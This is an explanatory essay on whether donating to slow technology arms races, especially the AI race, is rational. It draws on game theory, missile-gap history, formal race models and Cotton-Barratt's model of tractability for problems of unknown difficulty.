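# Is it rational to donate to reducing arms races when no solution is known?

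## What is a technology race, and what can a donor pay for?

A technology race is a competition in which states or companies develop a dangerous technology faster, or less safely, than they otherwise would because each fears that a rival will develop it first. The best-known example is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other examples are the competition over biological weapons and the current one among companies and governments over artificial intelligence (AI). "Arms race" is the more familiar term, but it fits poorly when the technology also has ordinary uses, as AI does.

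Governments, scholars and private donors have tried for decades to slow such races, but nobody has a method that reliably works. A donor could instead buy mosquito nets, whose effects researchers have measured. Does it make sense to give money to a problem that may have no solution?

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Two rivals, A and B, can each hold back or race. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

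| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but A may still race. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. If each side is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both race and get 2 each instead of 4.

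Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that the political scientist Robert Jervis applied to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In Jervis's version, a group of hunters will all eat well if everyone helps trap the stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others lose the stag. No hunter prefers rabbit, but one may leave because he suspects that another will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

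If racing while the other side holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then best whatever the other side does, because it is worth 5 rather than 4 if the other side holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side races. Trust doesn't help, at least if the rivals meet only once. If they expect to meet repeatedly, as Jervis points out, the game looks more like the stag hunt, and each would give up its power to cheat if the others gave up theirs.

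The difference affects what a donor can achieve. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough, because A will act differently if inspections raise its confidence in B from 60 to 70 per cent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing cheats, and a private foundation usually can't do that. Which game a real race resembles depends on how leaders rank the outcomes, and outsiders can only guess at that. If a technology might destroy its own builder, the race is probably more like a stag hunt, since winning alone is worth less. Researchers have analysed this effect in detail using formal models of races.

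Unlike the hunters, states also face the security dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened anyone with a coast or colonies. Fear can also cause planners to overlook options. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and favours building, but does not mention the possibility that neither would build.

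### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it put the first satellite into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were pulling ahead in a weapon against which there was no defence. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, uses this perceived "missile gap" as the main historical example in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, which makes a case for giving. According to Founders Pledge, the United States rushed to build ICBMs, and a 1961 intelligence estimate then showed that the Soviets had only four when the rush began, while the United States had about forty.

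Both numbers are roughly right, but the dates are wrong. In 1957 neither side had an ICBM in service. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American one became operational in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960, and only two Soviet missiles were deployed by the end of 1960. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists American figures of 6 for 1959, 13 for 1960 and 60 for 1961, so "about forty" fits some point in 1961, when the sprint was well under way.

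The figure of four launchers appears in a later American estimate, not the 1961 one. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), printed by the Office of the Historian, the intelligence agencies estimated 10 to 25 launchers, and the Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50. The later estimate, which covers forces as of October 1963 and is also in the Office of the Historian's collection, put deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers on a single site. The historian Dwayne Day also writes in *Of myths and missiles* that there were only ever four.

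Figures from the Arms Control Association and from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, show how far off the forecasts had been.

| Who estimated, and when | For what date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
| Air Force, 1960 | mid-1961 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | mid-1961 | about 50 |
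| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later intelligence | first-generation force | 4 launchers |

Much of the fear of a missile gap came from ignorance. American spy planes could not photograph the whole of the Soviet Union, and as Day describes it, Air Force analysts could always suppose that the missing missiles were in the part nobody had seen. The Air Force also stood to gain money from a large threat, and the Democrats stood to gain votes, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The missile gap is therefore a somewhat impure example of a security dilemma, because one side was bluffing and some people on the other side stood to gain from believing the bluff.

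After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, by Bird and Bird's count. The build-up continued even after it learned how small the Soviet missile force was. Gartner gives 213 American ICBMs for 1962 and 627 for 1963. Founders Pledge concludes that the race hastened weapons development on both sides. The evidence for this is good on the American side, but the effect on the Soviet side is harder to show. In 1961 the intelligence agencies attributed the small first Soviet force mainly to its cumbersome missile, and they already expected a build-up as soon as a less cumbersome one was ready.

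The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that Americans had drawn the wrong general lesson from this one episode. He wrote (1974) that the United States underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy for a period far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. If he was right, better information would not always calm a race, because it would sometimes show that the rival was ahead of expectations.

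Founders Pledge adds an example from biological weapons in which the error was more complete. When President Nixon publicly renounced these weapons, the Soviet leadership thought the announcement was a trick and continued the largest biological weapons programme in history, according to the memoir of Ken Alibek, who ran the programme.

### What money can buy

Satellites and a well-placed Soviet colonel settled the missile question, and no philanthropist paid for either. A private donor cannot sign a treaty, inspect a silo, or punish a state that cheats. Governments can sign treaties, but no authority above them can enforce what they sign, and Jervis starts his argument from this fact. A donation therefore has to work through other people's decisions.

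Founders Pledge favours funding track 2 dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival countries (track 1 talks are official). Participants share what they know about their own country's programmes and report what they learn to their governments. A state that knows little about a rival has reason to plan for the worst case, and the hope is that this information will narrow the range of bad cases it must plan for. The talks are meant to raise p in the table above.

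The sums are small compared with defence budgets. Founders Pledge reports a grant of $100,000 for a US–China dialogue on military AI run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and another of €115,000 for talks in Thailand organised by the groups INHR and CACDA, where experts from the United States, China and elsewhere discussed AI in combination with other weapons of mass destruction. It has also recommended FAR AI, the umbrella organisation for a series of meetings between Western and Chinese AI scientists that began in October 2023. None of this measures what the dialogues achieved. Founders Pledge lists as open questions how many dialogues are enough and how much it matters whether they become official. It also solicits donations to the fund through which it supports them, so its account may be somewhat enthusiastic.

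Donors can also fund research on verification, the ways one party can check that another is keeping an agreement. This work can be quite technical, covering what an inspector would need to measure and how a country could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Other donations support policy work, in which think tanks draft treaty language or advise officials on export rules and crisis hotlines, or public campaigns that try to make voters and politicians care enough to act. Donors can also pay to train specialists through fellowships or university posts. Founders Pledge describes expertise in AI governance as scarce in many countries, and a ministry that wants to negotiate limits on a technology will need somebody who understands it.

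### How donors compare one gift with another

The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If a $100,000 gift has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing $1 billion of damage and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is $1 million. If it also has a one in 2,000 chance of causing the same amount of damage, its expected value drops to $500,000. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities.

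The relevant effect for a donor is that of the marginal donation, which is one more gift on top of what others will spend anyway. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. A donor can learn little about this from a field's total achievements, or from a project's success if another funder would have paid for it. If Brookings would have held its dialogue regardless, the $100,000 paid for whatever Brookings did with the money it saved.

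Donors who compare whole problems often estimate the good done per extra dollar as the product of three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources is expected to solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents. For example, $100,000 adds 1 per cent to a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent to a field that spends $1 billion. For technology races, importance is seldom in doubt and neglectedness can at least be measured, so the main uncertainty is tractability, the factor with the least evidence when a problem has no known solution.

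Spending on preventing races is harder to count than it sounds, though. Founders Pledge estimates that in 2023 the world invested $250 in making AI more powerful for every $1 it spent on making it safe. The estimate covers AI safety as a whole and doesn't separate out spending on keeping rivals from racing. That work might be far less neglected if the total includes foreign ministries' budgets.

### An early answer, and what the question means

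Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, raised the donor's question in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected governments to eventually control the development of advanced AI and feared that hostility between them would lead them to skimp on safety. His possible remedies include better verification, better-designed treaties, scholarship on the causes of arms races, stronger international institutions, more trade and less nationalism. A donor could plausibly advance the first few, but the last ones would take generations.

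He was tentative about cost-effectiveness. Many people besides effective altruists (people who try to find where money does the most good) want world peace, so he did not expect to find cheap opportunities that everyone else had overlooked. But nuclear nonproliferation seemed to him underfunded even compared with charities that fight poverty. He suspected that technical research on making advanced AI safe, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, had higher expected value than promoting international cooperation. Still, he thought it could be valuable to encourage donors who did not want to fund that research to give to international cooperation instead. He also worried that publicity might start a race. The essay includes no calculations to support these views, and it is best read as an informed hunch from a time when few people had thought about the matter.

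Still, the hunch separates two meanings of "rational." It can mean that a gift is a permissible use of money, in that the donor has reason to expect more good than harm from it and holds no beliefs that make it foolish. Many gifts meet this standard, including gifts to museums. It can also mean that the gift is the best use of the money among everything the donor could have funded. Tomasik's answer was roughly yes to the first and probably no to the second. Evidence that a dialogue does some good supports the first but provides almost no support for the second, because the best use depends on how much good the alternatives would do.

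"No solution is known" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a remedy is untested, as with inspection schemes for AI that nobody has yet tried on a real agreement, in which case people at least learn something from a failed attempt. It may also mean that experts dispute whether the remedies work. Ted Greenwood, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop at the time. As counterpoints, the essay cites the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who advocates arms control for nanotechnology, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on blinding lasers. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Greenwood was writing about technical progress, and a ban can keep a weapon out of use without stopping anyone from learning how to make it.

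Or it may mean that a solution is impossible. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in the same essay, argued that a global agreement on AI weapons would meet the "insuperable obstacles" that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and that international institutions could not verify a ban. If that is true of every possible agreement, a gift toward one has no value beyond its side effects. But his argument is about worldwide agreements to give up or regulate AI weapons, with every producer under inspection. Two governments could attempt something much smaller, such as agreeing to warn each other of accidents or to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and the failure of disarmament is weak evidence that they cannot manage it.

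## What would make a race less dangerous?

A donor who wants to make a race less dangerous needs to know what would have to change. Economists and political scientists have studied this with mathematical models in which each rival pursues its own interests. They look for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no rival would do better by changing course alone. The models are simple and their numbers are mostly illustrative, but they are useful because they show that several popular ideas for calming a race work only under particular conditions.

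### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

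Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard will therefore undercut the leader if

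s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level as high as D/e without provoking the laggard, and it gains nothing by choosing a lower one. It therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, which matches the paper's result.

Suppose the lead, D, is 0.2, meaning that the laggard could close the gap by giving up 20 points of safety. If enmity, e, is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while keeping e at 1 has the same effect as halving enmity. If enmity falls to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

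The 60 per cent figure is a best case. At e = 0.5 the laggard might take no precautions, even though it is going to lose, and the leader would then have to cut its own to 0.2 to stay ahead. This is also an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing course alone, and the chance of disaster is back at 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for any number of teams, each with a capability chosen at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The values in the table come from these formulas with µ = 1.

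| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the danger in every column, and more teams usually increase it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) reports a related result, that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed. In the older model, however, extra teams reduce the danger if µ is high, so that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

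Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. µ depends mostly on the technology, and they see little anyone can do about it except steer research toward approaches in which cutting corners doesn't save much time.

### When the laggard is desperate

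A bigger lead always helps in the two-team case above, but not always in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, or deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands well. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

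A state that is behind has only crude technology, which is risky to deploy. If enmity is moderate, or if the crude technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the crude technology might well win, the laggard deploys it anyway. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is behind, but close enough that cutting a corner could win the race. The leader may rush too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands.

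This is awkward for a donor who wants to fund work on export controls, say, in order to preserve one country's lead. The effect depends on how hostile the two countries are and how good the laggard's second-rate technology is. Stafford and colleagues advise against reading their results as a reason to manipulate the gap, and think it may be better to work on enmity. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster. (Their results describe the safest equilibrium when there are several, so real rivals could do worse.)

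They also find that safety research can increase the danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, both states hold off, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. If research cuts the chance from 21 to 16 per cent, each use of the powerful version is safer, but the overall risk goes up because the states now use it when they otherwise wouldn't have.

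Past that point, improvements do reduce the overall risk. They are also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals are probably using the dangerous version already. Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a possible real case, because major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous ones for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade them to go ahead.

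### Paying the laggard with knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that rivals would keep without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The bargain resembles the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

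In the model, two states do AI research. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits, but research also causes accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce "transformative AI", which benefits whoever gets it first and harms the other. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, the pact ends for good and they go back to competing.

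Paying the laggard cash to stop racing often doesn't work. The leader would pull further ahead every year until it had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal while it still has a chance. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard can always start racing again, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

The pact may require a gap of the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather not share. This happens when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final prize are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up even without a pact, and if they are worth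 too much, no pact holds at any gap.

These conditions are fairly narrow, and nobody knows how to count discoveries in a real race. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over everything it had found up to a certain date. Donors can use the general idea that a laggard may need something in return for its restraint, and that what it gets should leave it able to retaliate.

### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

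Founders Pledge argues for unofficial dialogue on the assumption that rivals who know more about each other will be less afraid. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since in their model the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

That comparison matters less than it may seem, because a donor can't stop a government from knowing what its own laboratories can do. A more realistic choice is between rivals who know only their own capabilities and rivals who know everyone's. In the table above, moving from the first to the second makes no difference at e = 1 and reduces the danger at e = 0.5. But with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, it raises the chance of disaster from 33 per cent to 42 per cent.

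Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, explain this as two opposing effects. Rivals who learn about each other compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead if they find that they are close. Einstein's regret, which they quote, is an example of the first effect. He said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

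Which effect is larger depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let state 1 win with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent of the time at m = 10. As m grows, the model approaches the original one. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when m is high. This makes sense, since two states that are nearly level have a strong reason to shave their safety only if a tiny advantage will settle the race.

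The results also conflict because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to beat it. Stafford and Trager point out that rivals who meet repeatedly can also use information to detect and respond to cheating, and without some such information they couldn't make a conditional agreement. They add that the harm in the older model comes partly from assuming that teams know exactly what it would take to win, which is not yet true of advanced AI.

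Telling two bitter, closely matched rivals how close they are could make things worse. It is much more likely to help if each learns whether the other is keeping to an agreed limit. A dialogue may provide some of both kinds of information, so a donor should probably ask which kind it is meant to produce.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who oppose slowing down think that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment,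 that Alibaba's chief executive had announced shortly after the call. If racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance achieves nothing.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, that winning may bring less benefit than advocates of racing think, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, which is essentially the stag hunt. They argue that its risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI are so high that rational states would prefer mutual restraint.

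*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), treats the disagreement as one about numbers. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe, and σ measures how unpredictable the race is, so it works like the inverse of m above. The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states.

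| Assumptions | Both race | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

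The middle column is a stag hunt, where reassurance could work. In the first row, a government that thought losing control of AI would be only as bad as winning is good (C = 1) would race, but one that thought it would be five times as bad would pause if it expected its rival to pause. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may therefore disagree with people who call it a stag hunt mainly about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how bad governments think it would be.

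This is more complicated when one state is ahead. In the first row, a state that leads by 0.2 will pause on its own once C passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C passes 3.6, so only the laggard races when C is between those values.

This result calls for caution. "Pausing" in the model means putting safety first, and somebody still wins in the end, so a permanent ban would be a different and probably less attractive proposal. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys that asked different questions. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that C has crossed any threshold, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January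 2025. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised one of the letters.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

The states in that model choose only once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

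In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further the firm goes. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the lower rate β.

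The result depends on the size of the danger, which the paper sums up in one number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. This threshold is the profit growth that both firms give up if both slow to the speed of safety research, and at such low risk the sacrifice isn't worth it.
- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. This threshold is the growth a firm gives up by slowing alone, so above it a brief slowdown pays even against a rival that never slows.
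- In between, the firms may end up either racing or slowing down together.

One of the paper's examples is an intermediate case. A firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profits if it races. If it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the leader gets about 0.370 by the same formulas. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that the rival will join it. It needs much less trust than the players in the invented stag hunt at the start, where the chance had to be two thirds, because it can find out what its rival will do by giving up a small lead.

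Starting early matters, however. If the firms have already gone too far beyond what safety research can handle, they lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so they keep racing.

The main reply to this is that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding. A country that had promised to pause would still have its researchers and computers, so it could resume in secret. By the time anyone noticed, it might have a lead that no retaliation could undo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who think each state would have an incentive to defect even if both would be better off with a pause.

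In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model that fits this objection well, firms see each other's progress only after a delay L, for instance because a company uses a new system internally before releasing it. A firm that cheats gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If the danger is low, a joint slowdown fails however short the delay is. If the danger is moderate, the slowdown holds only if L is below some limit. If the danger is high enough, it holds for any delay, since a firm that raced ahead would mostly endanger itself.

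The objection is therefore strongest in the middle range, which is also where agreements are most needed. It is a good reason to doubt an unmonitored pause, but a weaker argument against one with outside evaluators inside each company, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest as a way to shorten L. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that others would probably notice. They also find that some knowledge-sharing pacts hold even when the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all. Both papers assume that a cheat would suffer from the disaster it caused, and a government that didn't believe this would break out whenever it could.

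### Which levers hold up

Reducing enmity is the most dependable of these measures. It reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' models and never increases it in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, and a smaller winner's advantage has a similar effect in Roussel and colleagues' model. The exceptions involve bargains. In the example where the knowledge-sharing pact works at a gap of two, the harm from losing the race is 4 per period. If the harm falls to 1, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. A donor probably needn't worry about reducing enmity between two great powers that far, though. The harder problem is that none of these models includes an outsider who spends money to reduce enmity, so they can't be used to estimate how much $100,000 would reduce it.

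When both sides think a disaster is likely or would be very harmful, they consistently have more reason to hold back, whether or not they trust each other. If only the leader is convinced, it may pause while the laggard races, or it may even speed up if it fears the laggard's carelessness more than its own. This favours joint scientific work on the risks, or talks that reach both governments, over a campaign in one country.

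The size of the lead matters in nearly every model, but a longer lead can make a race either safer or more dangerous. It lets the leader in Armstrong's model be more careful, and it can persuade a laggard with no hope of winning to give up. But it can also make a capable laggard desperate, or leave the leader with no reason to offer a deal. A donor would need to know a lot about a particular race before trying to widen or narrow the gap.

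Safety research can also either discourage or encourage racing, depending on the kind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe speed. But making it less risky to exceed that speed encourages racing, much as in the example where a technology becomes just safe enough to use. This suggests research that expands what rivals can do safely is more likely to help than research that makes reckless development somewhat less likely to end in disaster.

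## How do you judge tractability when the difficulty is unknown?

The models of racing give some idea of what would have to change, but not of how much changing it would cost. A donor who wants two governments to agree on limits for AI doesn't know whether that would take $10 million, $10 billion or more than anyone will ever spend, so tractability seems impossible to estimate.

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, proposed a way to judge tractability when nobody knows how hard a problem is, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He had in mind problems that need solving only once and don't resemble anything people have costed before, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling an old conjecture in mathematics. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it repeats a known task, so people can estimate the cost fairly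 well. He thought that lobbying for a systemic change might be more like building the fusion reactor.

### The box model

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, and is solved once total spending reaches D. Any smaller total achieves nothing. Nobody knows D beforehand, so a donor has to assign probabilities to its possible values. If the donor doesn't know even the order of magnitude, no tenfold range should get a probability much above about 30 per cent.

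Plotted against the logarithm of D, a belief like this is a broad hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, so that D is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between them. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. The chance of success is 10 per cent once total spending reaches $2 million, 20 per cent at $4 million, 30 per cent at $8 million, and so on for about ten doublings. Each doubling adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln 1,000, because it covers the same width of the box. But the first doubling costs $1 million and the last costs $500 million. Neglectedness matters because a dollar therefore adds about 500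 times as much to the chance of success at the beginning as at the end.

The box is a crude approximation, since real beliefs tail off gradually instead of ending abruptly. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It is less accurate when part of the cost is predictable. For example, an arms agreement may need trained inspectors and equipment however clever the idea behind it is, in which case total spending below their cost has no chance of success.

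The box also assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader asked about this, Cotton-Barratt replied that if a solution exists with probability p, the work is worth exactly p times what it would be worth if a solution certainly existed.

### From a chance to a value per dollar

In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt used this to estimate the value of an extra dollar. He assumes that the dollar usually makes a solution arrive slightly sooner, and seldom affects whether one is ever found. If the world spends R dollars a year, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If a solution is worth B per year, the gain is B/R.

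He then assumes that spending grows at a steady rate and that D follows the box model. The growth rate cancels out, because faster growth raises each year's chance of a solution but also makes today's dollar a smaller share of the spending when the solution comes. The expected value per dollar is roughly

pB / (R ln(y/z)), where

- p is the chance that somebody solves the problem before total spending reaches y,
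- B is the yearly benefit of having a solution,
- R is current yearly spending,
- z is total spending so far, and
- y is the upper bound on the difficulty.

B measures importance, 1/R measures neglectedness, and p/ln(y/z) is tractability.

For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success before total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22. The inputs are rough, and the estimate assumes that other funders don't react to the gift and that the solution arrives all at once. He thinks assumptions like these usually make the answer wrong by no more than a factor of two or three.

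We know least about the upper bound y, but it affects the estimate surprisingly little because only its logarithm enters the formula. Raising the upper bound for fusion from 100 to 10,000 times the spending so far lowers the value per dollar from $22 to $11. Raising it to a million times still leaves a value of $7.

Ignorance about p matters much more. If the chance that fusion can work at all is 0.5 per cent instead of 50, a dollar is worth 22 cents. Cotton-Barratt's example of a hopeless case is a perpetual motion machine. The value is also very low if success is possible but not yet within reach. The next doubling of spending on starships, for example, won't send people to other stars. He allows for this by multiplying tractability by another factor, which is close to zero when current spending is far below the range where success is plausible.

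A treaty between two rivals could fail because one of them would never accept limits, or would accept them only after a change of leadership that no donor can bring about. A donor will learn more by looking into these possibilities than by estimating whether the work would cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

### A small gift before a deadline

Solving fusion a few hours sooner is useful, but a technology race may have a deadline. An agreement may be worthless if it comes after somebody has deployed the dangerous technology. The donor then needs to know how much a gift raises the chance of success before the deadline, which the box model can give directly.

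The following numbers are illustrative. Others will have spent a total of $500 million by the deadline, and the donor adds $1 million. There is a 30 per cent chance that the problem is soluble with D somewhere in the box, whose bounds differ by a factor of 1,000 and have $500 million between them. The gift makes the difference only if D lies between $500 million and $501 million, and the chance of that is

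0.3 × ln(501/500) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.000087,

or about 1 in 11,500. The table repeats the calculation for other bounds and other values of p.

| Upper bound ÷ lower bound | p = 0.3 | p = 0.03 | p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 384,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 115,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The range of possible difficulties is 100,000 times wider in the bottom row than in the top row, but the chance is only six times lower. Cutting p by a factor of 100 cuts the chance by the same factor. The amount others spend matters almost as directly. If they spend $50 million instead of $500 million, and that sum is also inside the box, the first figure in the middle row rises to about 1 in 1,200.

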